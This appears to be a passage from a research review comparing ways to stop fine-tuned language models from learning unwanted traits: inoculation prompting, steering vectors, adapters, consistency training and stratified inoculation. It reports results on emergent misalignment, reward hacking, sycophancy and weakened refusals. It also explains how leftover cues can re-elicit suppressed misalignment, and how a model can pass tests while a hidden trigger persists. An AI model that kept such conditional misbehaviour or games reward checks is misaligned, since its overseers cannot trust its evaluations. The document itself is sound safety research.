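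With the inoculation prompt restored, the model trained on its own answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the model trained on Qwen's answers. Training the model on its own answers also eliminated the misalignment that a harmless variant of the prompt and an opposite instruction had triggered. In tests on other models, the method helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

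Explaining away can account for part of this, since the model wrote the answers under the prompt, and the prompt therefore leaves little error to correct. In further tests on DeepSeek and Qwen, conditional misalignment rose with the loss on the training data, as this explanation predicts. But 11.6% is still high for data that the model wrote under the same prompt.

Misalignment was also lower when the training data included written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on Qwen's wrong answers was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the restored prompt. When Qwen reasoned before answering, the rate was 6.3% if the researchers removed the reasoning from the data and 3.1% if they left it in. They suggest that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation prompt because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. However, most of the improvement appeared even without the reasoning text. The data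 with the reasoning removed still contained the empty markers that normally enclose it, and the researchers suspect that this format also has an effect. They also switched reasoning off for the tests, which made the test context less like the training data that contained reasoning.

These findings may explain why inoculation looked better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Those models trained on their own answers, reasoned throughout, and were tested without the inoculation prompt. When Anthropic's team rewrote finished episodes to include the prompt and trained a model to imitate them, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues add that reward hacking is less harmful than most of the behaviour they studied, and they suspect that inoculation works less well for behaviour that a model already associates strongly with malice. They did not run reinforcement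 learning.

### Predicting which prompts act as cues

Developers could search for cues more easily if they could predict which prompts bring a trait back. The obvious predictor is how closely a prompt resembles the inoculation prompt in wording or meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared this predictor with a measure taken inside the model.

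They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of bad advice, using an inoculation prompt that described a malicious assistant. After training, the smaller model's misalignment was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt restored. They then measured misalignment under many other system prompts.

For each prompt t, they also recorded the activation h(q, t) at the last token before the answer to question q. They compared it with μ, the average activation at the same point over the inoculated training examples:

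similarity(t) = average over q of cos(h(q, t), μ).

A high value means the prompt puts the model in a state similar to its state during training. The researchers measured similarity and misalignment on separate sets of questions. They also ran the experiment with capital letters as the suppressed habit. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by their effect, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

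| Suppressed behaviour | Model size | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text measure is a language model's estimate of how similar two prompts are in meaning, but it was useless for capital letters. This helps explain why instructions with the opposite meaning can act as cues, since two prompts can ask for opposite things and still put the model in similar states.

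Kwon and colleagues stress that their results are correlational, since they did not change the activations to see whether the trait followed. The similarity could also partly reflect the model's readiness to show the trait. For capital letters, the best layer was the last or nearly the last, where the activation largely determines the next token, so a high similarity may mean little more than that the model is about to write a capital letter. The misalignment result is less open to this objection because the best layers were nearer the middle. The measure also requires a list of candidate prompts, so it can rank possible cues but cannot find one that nobody has thought of.

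*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) built its inoculation prompts around a newly learned token instead of an ordinary phrase. Every test prompt that contained the token raised misalignment, but only in models that had gone through fine-tuning. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms often raised it too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs. Even a token created for this purpose therefore did not restrict the trait to one exact cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a variant, stratified inoculation prompting, to narrow the range of triggers.

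### Adapters and steering vectors as cues

Inoculation adapters should leave fewer cues, because users can't type an adapter into a prompt. Riché and colleagues tested this in three experiments where inoculation prompting was known to leave unexpected cues. They gave each trained model four kinds of system prompt that might act as cues: negations of the inoculation prompt, prompts with the same sentence structure, harmless sentences that shared its key words, and personas from the subject of the training data. For comparison, they also used irrelevant prompts and no prompt. Each model answered each of 48 questions 40 times under every prompt.

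| Method | Prompts that brought the trait back |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | All four kinds |
| Basic adapter | None |
| Gated adapter | Weak effects in one experiment |
| Complementary-gated adapter | Clear effects in two experiments, but weaker than with inoculation prompting |

The team chose experiments in which prompting was known to fail, so the table shows that adapters can avoid the problem but not how often prompting causes it. The results for the gated adapters make sense, because wherever a gate weakens the inoculation adapter, it leaves more of the trait for the other weights to learn.

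The four kinds of prompt might have missed the adapters' cues, so the researchers also used an automated auditor. It held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models. The researchers collected the 50 user messages that drew the most harmful replies from each model and gave the combined set to every model. On these messages, the models trained with basic or gated adapters were not significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence that such cues are absent or much reduced.

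Riché's team argues that when an adapter is used, the trait is more likely to be gone than hidden, because the adapter it might depend on has been removed. This is a good reason to expect safer behaviour, but the team says some of the trait may remain inactive in the task adapter. For someone who can only chat with the model, an inactive trait is effectively absent. Reattaching the old adapter would directly test whether the trait remains.

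Researchers have compared steering vectors with inoculation prompting in four settings: agreeing with wrong arithmetic, giving false trivia answers, reward hacking, and answering in particular languages. When they restored the inoculation prompt after training, the steered models showed less of the trait than the inoculated models in every setting except reward hacking, where the two were about equal.

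This test favours steering, because only the inoculated models had seen the prompt in training. The equivalent cue for a steered model is the vector used in its training. In the trivia setting, the steered models also did better when the researchers added the vector back, but that vector caused little misalignment in any model. Models trained without protection gave misaligned answers only 2.6% of the time in the trivia setting and 1.4% in the reward-hacking setting, so small differences there mean little. The arithmetic and language results are more informative because those traits were much easier to produce.

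Steering probably leaves fewer cues that a user could supply by accident. It does not eliminate them, since the malice that remained in Grant's steered model depended heavily on the system prompt.

For gradient routing, the closest test so far is an experiment by Ward and colleagues, in which a routed model never cheated even when instructed to. But an explicit instruction is an obvious cue, so the result is little evidence of how a routed model would respond to unexpected ones.

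### Consistency training as a remedy

If an inoculated model behaves well without the prompt, developers can use that behaviour to correct what it does with the prompt. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried this on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a request.

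1. Fine-tune the model on bad advice with an inoculation prompt.
2. Remove the prompt and collect 200 of the model's answers.
3. Put the inoculation prompt in front of the same questions, and keep the answers unchanged.
4. Train the model on these pairs for one pass.

In a second version, they discarded any misaligned answers before step 3, which left about 126 pairs.

After inoculated training on dangerous sports advice, the models were almost never misaligned without the inoculation prompt, but were misaligned 28.9% to 40.4% of the time with it. Consistency training brought misalignment with the prompt close to zero in all three models, with or without the filter, and misalignment without the prompt stayed near zero. Results were similar for the other kinds of bad advice tested. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced the misalignment only partly, so the pairing with the inoculation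 prompt matters.

The researchers also trained models with a neutral prompt that named only the subject, such as sports advice. When they restored that prompt, the models showed a comparable amount of misalignment. The researchers take this as evidence that a trigger works because it describes the trait, but it seems to be evidence against that, since the neutral prompts didn't describe the trait. Naming the subject may be enough to create a cue, as Riché and Warncke's results with irrelevant prompts suggest.

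Consistency training also worked with system prompts that it had not used. The team tried 17 of these, including paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and personas that hinted at the trait. For sports advice, every paraphrase and persona produced misalignment at most 3% of the time. The rate was at most 4% for medical advice and 2% for financial advice, except with the strongest general request for malice. In that case, the model may partly have been obeying the request rather than responding to a cue left over from training.

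The method requires few resources, but the developer has to know the inoculation prompt and have a model that behaves well without it. It would be harder to use against accidental cues such as the fish recipes, where nobody knows what to put in front of the questions. Gautam and colleagues also found that using consistency training on another problem, to keep a model calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers, raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%.

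The toy example shows how a model could pass these tests while the cue still strengthens the trait. After inoculated training on mixed data, w is 0 and u is 1, so the trait appears only with the cue. Every consistency example contains the cue and shows none of the trait, so the two weights receive the same gradient, and training stops at w = −0.5 and u = 0.5. The trait's strength with the cue is now zero because a general shift away from the trait cancels the 0.5 that the cue still adds. Tests without the cue would not reveal this shift, since a misalignment rate cannot fall below zero. If later training reversed the shift, the cue would bring out the trait again.

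## What each method suppresses and what it spoils

Blocking an unwanted trait often weakens other traits the model has learned. In the capitals calibration, for example, steering and inoculation each removed about half of a harmless writing habit. Such losses could mean that the model stores the traits together, but they do not prove it, because a prompt or vector may be too imprecise to block only one. Results are more informative when the same method damages one wanted trait and spares another.

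### Data with a wanted and an unwanted trait

Setting the learning rate to zero would stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait, but it would also stop the model from learning any new skills. Riché and colleagues therefore used data that teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and measured both.

The choice of traits also affects how well a method appears to work. Suppose a researcher counts bad medical advice as the wanted skill and general malice as the unwanted trait. Any method that stops behaviour from spreading beyond medical questions will look excellent, although it would also stop a useful habit from spreading. Riché's team chose pairs in which both traits spread to unrelated questions, such as answering in French and being malicious. A method does well on such a pair only if it lets the wanted trait spread but not the unwanted one.

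To compare different pairs, they put the results on a common scale:

wanted = (W_method − W_original) / (W_clean − W_original)

unwanted = (U_method − U_original) / (U_mixed − U_original)

W and U are the measured strengths of the wanted and unwanted traits. "Original" is the model before fine-tuning, "clean" is ordinary training on data with only the wanted trait, and "mixed" is ordinary training on data with both. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. In an invented example, clean training raises the wanted trait from 10 to 80, and mixed training raises the unwanted one from 5 to 65. A method that ends at 66 and 17 keeps 0.8 of the wanted trait and 0.2 of the unwanted one. Its overall score is the difference, 0.6, and a perfect method would score 1.

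### Nine pairs of traits

The team ran nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Besides the traits described earlier, the wanted traits included citing academic sources, advertising products and using technical terms. The unwanted traits included a poetic style and broad misalignment from training on bad medical or financial advice.

They compared the three inoculation adapters with prompting, steering, concept ablation and a penalty on drifting from the original model. The penalty changes the training loss to

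L = L_task + λ × KL(trained model ‖ original model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' next-token predictions differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In most experiments, the researchers computed this difference on 1,000 ordinary instructions whose answers showed neither trait. A developer can use the penalty without knowing what the unwanted trait is. But answering an ordinary question in French is a departure from the original model just as answering it maliciously is, so the penalty works against both traits.

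The table gives the average results of the five methods that did best.

| Method | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic adapter | Less than with steering or prompting | Most strongly |
| Gated adapter | About as much as with steering | More than with steering |
| Complementary-gated adapter | About as much as with ordinary training | About as much as with steering |
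| Preventative steering | Less than with prompting | More than with prompting |
| Inoculation prompting | About as much as with ordinary training | Less than with steering |

Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly usually kept less of the wanted one. The drift penalty did worst overall, even with the best of three values of λ for each experiment. Concept ablation also did worse than the methods in the table.

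This ranking is tentative. Results varied widely between experiments, and the confidence intervals for the averages are too wide to show how much better the adapters are than steering or prompting. Within the misalignment experiments, the intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 480 answers to only 48 questions as independent.

The team's choices partly favoured the older methods. In the four misalignment experiments, they reported the best of three versions each of prompting and steering, but tried only one version of the basic adapter. Concept ablation is harder to judge because the team took the directions to ablate from the inoculation adapter, whereas the original method takes them from a model fine-tuned on the task.

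Concept ablation also requires developers to hold the ablated directions at an arbitrary constant. Casademunt explains that zero, their average or any other constant stops the model from using them. The choice can still affect the result, because it changes the model's behaviour during training, much as a steering vector does.

The trade-off could mean that wanted and unwanted traits overlap inside the model. But the control with an unrelated adapter suggested that some of what the model learns may also depend on the adapter's presence, so the model loses it when developers remove the adapter.

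### Subtracting and combining vectors

The comparison of steering with inoculation prompting in four settings, from the previous section, also measured how well each method suppressed the trait. In the arithmetic setting, steering with a vector made from prompts about the task removed almost all of Gemma 2B Instruct's sycophantic agreement with wrong answers. This was more than inoculation prompting removed, and it didn't make the model's own answers less accurate. But a vector made from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting.

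Two other settings used data that can cause broad misalignment: 6,000 trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers, and about 1,000 examples of reward hacking. Without either method, misalignment was only 2.6% and 1.4%, respectively, and both methods reduced it to zero. A critic questioned whether such small drops were statistically significant. The tests used only the eight questions that had given the higher rate in the original insecure-code study, and sampling more answers to them does not make the test much broader. These two settings therefore provide little evidence about which method suppresses misalignment better.

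The language setting is more informative because the traits are common and easy to measure. The researchers trained Mistral Small 24B on maths solutions, a third each in Spanish, French and German, and tested it on 100 new problems. Adding the vector for any one of these languages during training suppressed that language more than the best of several inoculation prompts did.

Developers can also subtract a vector during training to strengthen a trait, as the toy example predicts. When the researchers subtracted the Spanish vector, the finished model used much more Spanish. When they trained with a prompt that forbids Spanish, the finished model used less, although it should have used more if the prompt works like a negative vector. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports a similar result. Negative framings slightly reduced misalignment, possibly because the model treats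 implausible prompts as less real. Another possible explanation, which Tan's team gave for its owl experiment, is that merely mentioning a trait accounts for some of it in the data.

Subtracting a vector also strengthened sycophancy in the arithmetic setting and misalignment in the reward-hacking setting, where negated prompts did not. With the wrong trivia answers, neither method increased misalignment. So subtraction strengthens traits more reliably than negated prompts, but it does not always work.

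Developers can combine vectors too. One combination almost eliminated Spanish and French, leaving a model that answered mostly in German. Another gave finer control. Steering with the Spanish vector alone had left more French than German, so the researchers used

v = v_Spanish − 0.1 × v_German.

This suppressed Spanish and left French and German about equally common. Prompts had a weaker effect in the first case and failed in the second, which required a negated instruction.

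These results fit the idea that each language has its own direction in the model, but they are a limited test of selectivity. A model that answers less often in Spanish has to answer more often in another language, so an increase in German does not show that steering left its German unaffected. Other traits may also combine less easily. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that some pairs of persona vectors interfered destructively in existing models, though only when steering could change both traits.

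### Inoculating only the bad examples

Riché and Warncke found that an inoculation prompt in front of every example can weaken wanted traits too. If developers know which examples are bad, they can put the prompt in front of only those.

In one test of this idea, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data in which every answer showed a wanted habit, either capital letters or cited sources. Half of the answers also showed an unwanted trait, either malice, hallucination or sycophancy. The researchers tested all six pairings of habit and trait. With capital letters, selective inoculation suppressed the unwanted traits and kept more of the wanted habit than inoculating every example did. With cited sources, the two methods gave almost the same result, because inoculating every example hardly affected that habit.

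The same kind of prompt therefore damaged one wanted habit but not another, which suggests that some traits are harder to separate than others. The evidence is limited because each result comes from a single training run. With the source-citing data, hallucination also stayed common after inoculation, perhaps because the language model that added the sources had invented some of them.

The researchers then tried to write prompts without knowing the unwanted trait. One method had another language model read the data and flag suspicious examples. The other used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that were more active on the training answers than on the model's own answers, and turned the suspicious features into a prompt. These feature-based prompts suppressed the trait in the data about as well as a prompt written by someone who knew the trait. But training on one bad trait can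 strengthen others, as when training on malice increases sycophancy, and the feature-based prompts sometimes failed to prevent this.

#### When almost all the data are bad

*Don't Inoculate Everything* tests a harder case, where only 5% of the examples lack the unwanted trait. Its method, stratified inoculation, has four steps.

1. Choose examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait.
2. Repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training run.
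3. Put a varied prompt in front of each, such as a neutral instruction, an unrelated fact or an instruction to avoid the trait.
4. Put the same inoculation prompt in front of every other example.

The experiment covered six pairs of traits, with three training runs for each. Each cell in the table gives the strength of the wanted trait, then that of the unwanted one, both from 0 to 100. All three methods started with the same 5% of clean examples.

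| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Ordinary training | Every example inoculated | Stratified inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / sycophancy | 99.5 / 69.2 | 93.6 / 47.1 | 95.4 / 22.9 |
| French / capital letters | 32.0 / 83.0 | 52.9 / 11.5 | 71.2 / 4.7 |
| Stating its confidence / poetic style | 83.4 / 67.4 | 67.9 / 16.4 | 81.0 / 11.4 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 84.1 / 81.8 | 76.7 / 58.3 | 83.0 / 22.5 |
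| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 89.6 / 89.9 | 87.9 / 76.7 | 80.1 / 17.4 |
| Conditional advice / dangerous medical advice | 84.7 / 94.7 | 82.9 / 73.3 | 90.2 / 22.9 |

Stratified inoculation suppressed the unwanted trait more in all six pairs and kept more of the wanted trait in five, although two of those five gains could be due to chance. It avoided much of the trade-off that Riché and colleagues found, so at least part of a method's damage to wanted traits comes from how developers present the data.

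The exception was technical terms, where the score fell by 7.8 points compared with inoculating every example. Some of that drop may not be damage, because the harmful advice may have encouraged technical language. A model trained entirely on clean examples scored 83.1, compared with 89.6 for one given ordinary training on mostly harmful advice.

Stratified inoculation also led to less broad misalignment than inoculating every example. The rate was 12.6% instead of 28.5% for the financial data, 2.1% instead of 11.0% for the sports data, and 10.6% instead of 29.3% for the medical data. The financial comparison is less reliable because only about 36% of the stratified models' answers and half of the fully inoculated models' answers were coherent enough to count.

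Repeating the clean examples explains only some of the improvement. Repeating them just as often, but with the inoculation prompt in front of them too, gave better results than standard inoculation but worse results than stratified inoculation. The clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. In the French experiment, when the clean answers showed neither trait, the model spoke hardly more French after training than before.

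A simpler option is to discard the flawed data and train only on the clean 5%. On a scale like the one Riché's team used, one pass over these examples gave the model 56% of the wanted trait. Twenty passes gave it 91%, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation. The repeated training also left less of the unwanted trait when the researchers varied the test prompt. But in the financial experiment, almost half of the answers after 20 passes were too garbled to score. The flawed data were therefore useful, but less useful than a comparison with a single pass suggests.

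If flawed examples end up in the clean group, the model shows considerably more of the unwanted trait, but giving clean examples the inoculation prompt unnecessarily hardly changes suppression. Developers should therefore treat examples as clean only when they are confident about them, and the method still worked when just 1% of the data qualified. The researchers introduced these errors at random, whereas an automatic classifier might miss the same subtle cases every time.

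Models also scored higher on tests of general ability after stratified inoculation than after ordinary training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they averaged 46.6% compared with 37.1%. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, they averaged 53.5% compared with 46.9%. The stratified models had trained on clean examples five times as often, so the prompts may not be responsible for the difference.

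### Effects on refusing dangerous requests

A method can also spoil behaviour that the model learned before fine-tuning, such as refusing dangerous requests. Riché and colleagues found that direct requests for an unwanted trait could still bring it out after training with any of the adapters, and that these requests had less effect after ordinary training on clean data. They suspect that fine-tuning weakens refusals whatever the method.

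Inoculation prompting does not necessarily weaken earlier safety training. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* examined two models with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had chosen the pretraining text to encourage good behaviour, and found no measurable interference with the effects of that pretraining.

Tang and colleagues directly tested how preventative steering affects refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching persona vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then tested the models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and used a classifier to count how often the models complied.

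| Vector and model | Compliance at strength 0 | Compliance at strength 3 | Trait at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

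Without steering, the models showed the trait at 89% to 100%. Steering against hallucination therefore changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals occurred by a strength of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% in every model. In the fact-learning test, the same strength returned hallucination to its original level, but that test used steering at every layer and training on true facts.

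Tang's team concludes that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. A hallucination vector could plausibly include a general willingness to answer, since a model that never makes things up has to decline some questions. If the vector supplied that willingness during training, the model would learn less of it, or even learn to counteract it. The result is strong evidence that blocking hallucination this way affects other behaviour, but weaker evidence about where the model stores hallucination, because the overlap with refusal may be in the vector rather than in the model.

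The training data may also explain much of the effect. Without steering (strength 0), models trained on hallucinated answers complied with harmful requests far more often than models trained on sycophantic ones, so the hallucinated answers seem to have weakened refusals. Steering may mostly have prevented that damage. The team did not run HarmBench on the original models, so the results don't show whether steering preserved their refusals or made them stricter. The experiment also used only harmful requests, so a model that had begun to refuse harmless ones too would have looked safer.

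Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which varied between tests. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest, another set of unsafe requests. In Qwen2.5-14B, it stayed the same on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. Every figure comes from a single training run, so the rise in Llama may be noise. The falls of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are much less likely to be noise, especially as they appeared in all three models.

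MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength increased, and the answers stayed coherent. As in Chen's tests on clean data, a knowledge test alone would not have detected the change in the model's behaviour.

### What each method requires

Developers have to choose a method before training, and Riché and colleagues note that it is hard to predict which one will give the best trade-off. Choosing a prompt is also uncertain. Anthropic cautions that how strongly a prompt elicits a trait is a noisy predictor of how well it protects against it.

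The practical requirements are easier to compare. Inoculation prompting needs only a sentence of text, while Riché's procedure for making a persona vector has the original model write 5,000 answers for another model to score. Riché's inoculation adapters usually required about 5,000 examples of the unwanted trait and an extra training run. Concept ablation requires a person or another model to interpret candidate directions and decide which represent the trait. The drift penalty is the only method in the table that does not require developers to know what they want to suppress.

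| Method | Labels on the training data | Access to the model | Prompt that elicits the trait | Training from scratch | Main extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | None | Activations | Usually, to make the vector | No | Writing and scoring answers |
| Concept ablation | None | Activations | No | No | Finding and interpreting directions |
| Inoculation prompting | None | Fine-tuning service is enough | Yes | No | Almost none |
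| Stratified inoculation | A small clean subset | Fine-tuning service is enough | Yes | No | Finding clean examples |
| Inoculation adapter | None, but needs separate examples of the trait | Weights | No | No | Training another adapter |
| Drift penalty | None | Training loss and the original model's predictions | No | No | Running both models on neutral text |
| Conditional training | Every segment | Control tokens and text generation | No | Works best, but not essential | Scoring all the text |
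| Gradient routing | Some of the unwanted examples | Gradients and weights | No | In most tests on knowledge, but not for reward hacking | Training the extra part, and sometimes repairing the model after deletion |
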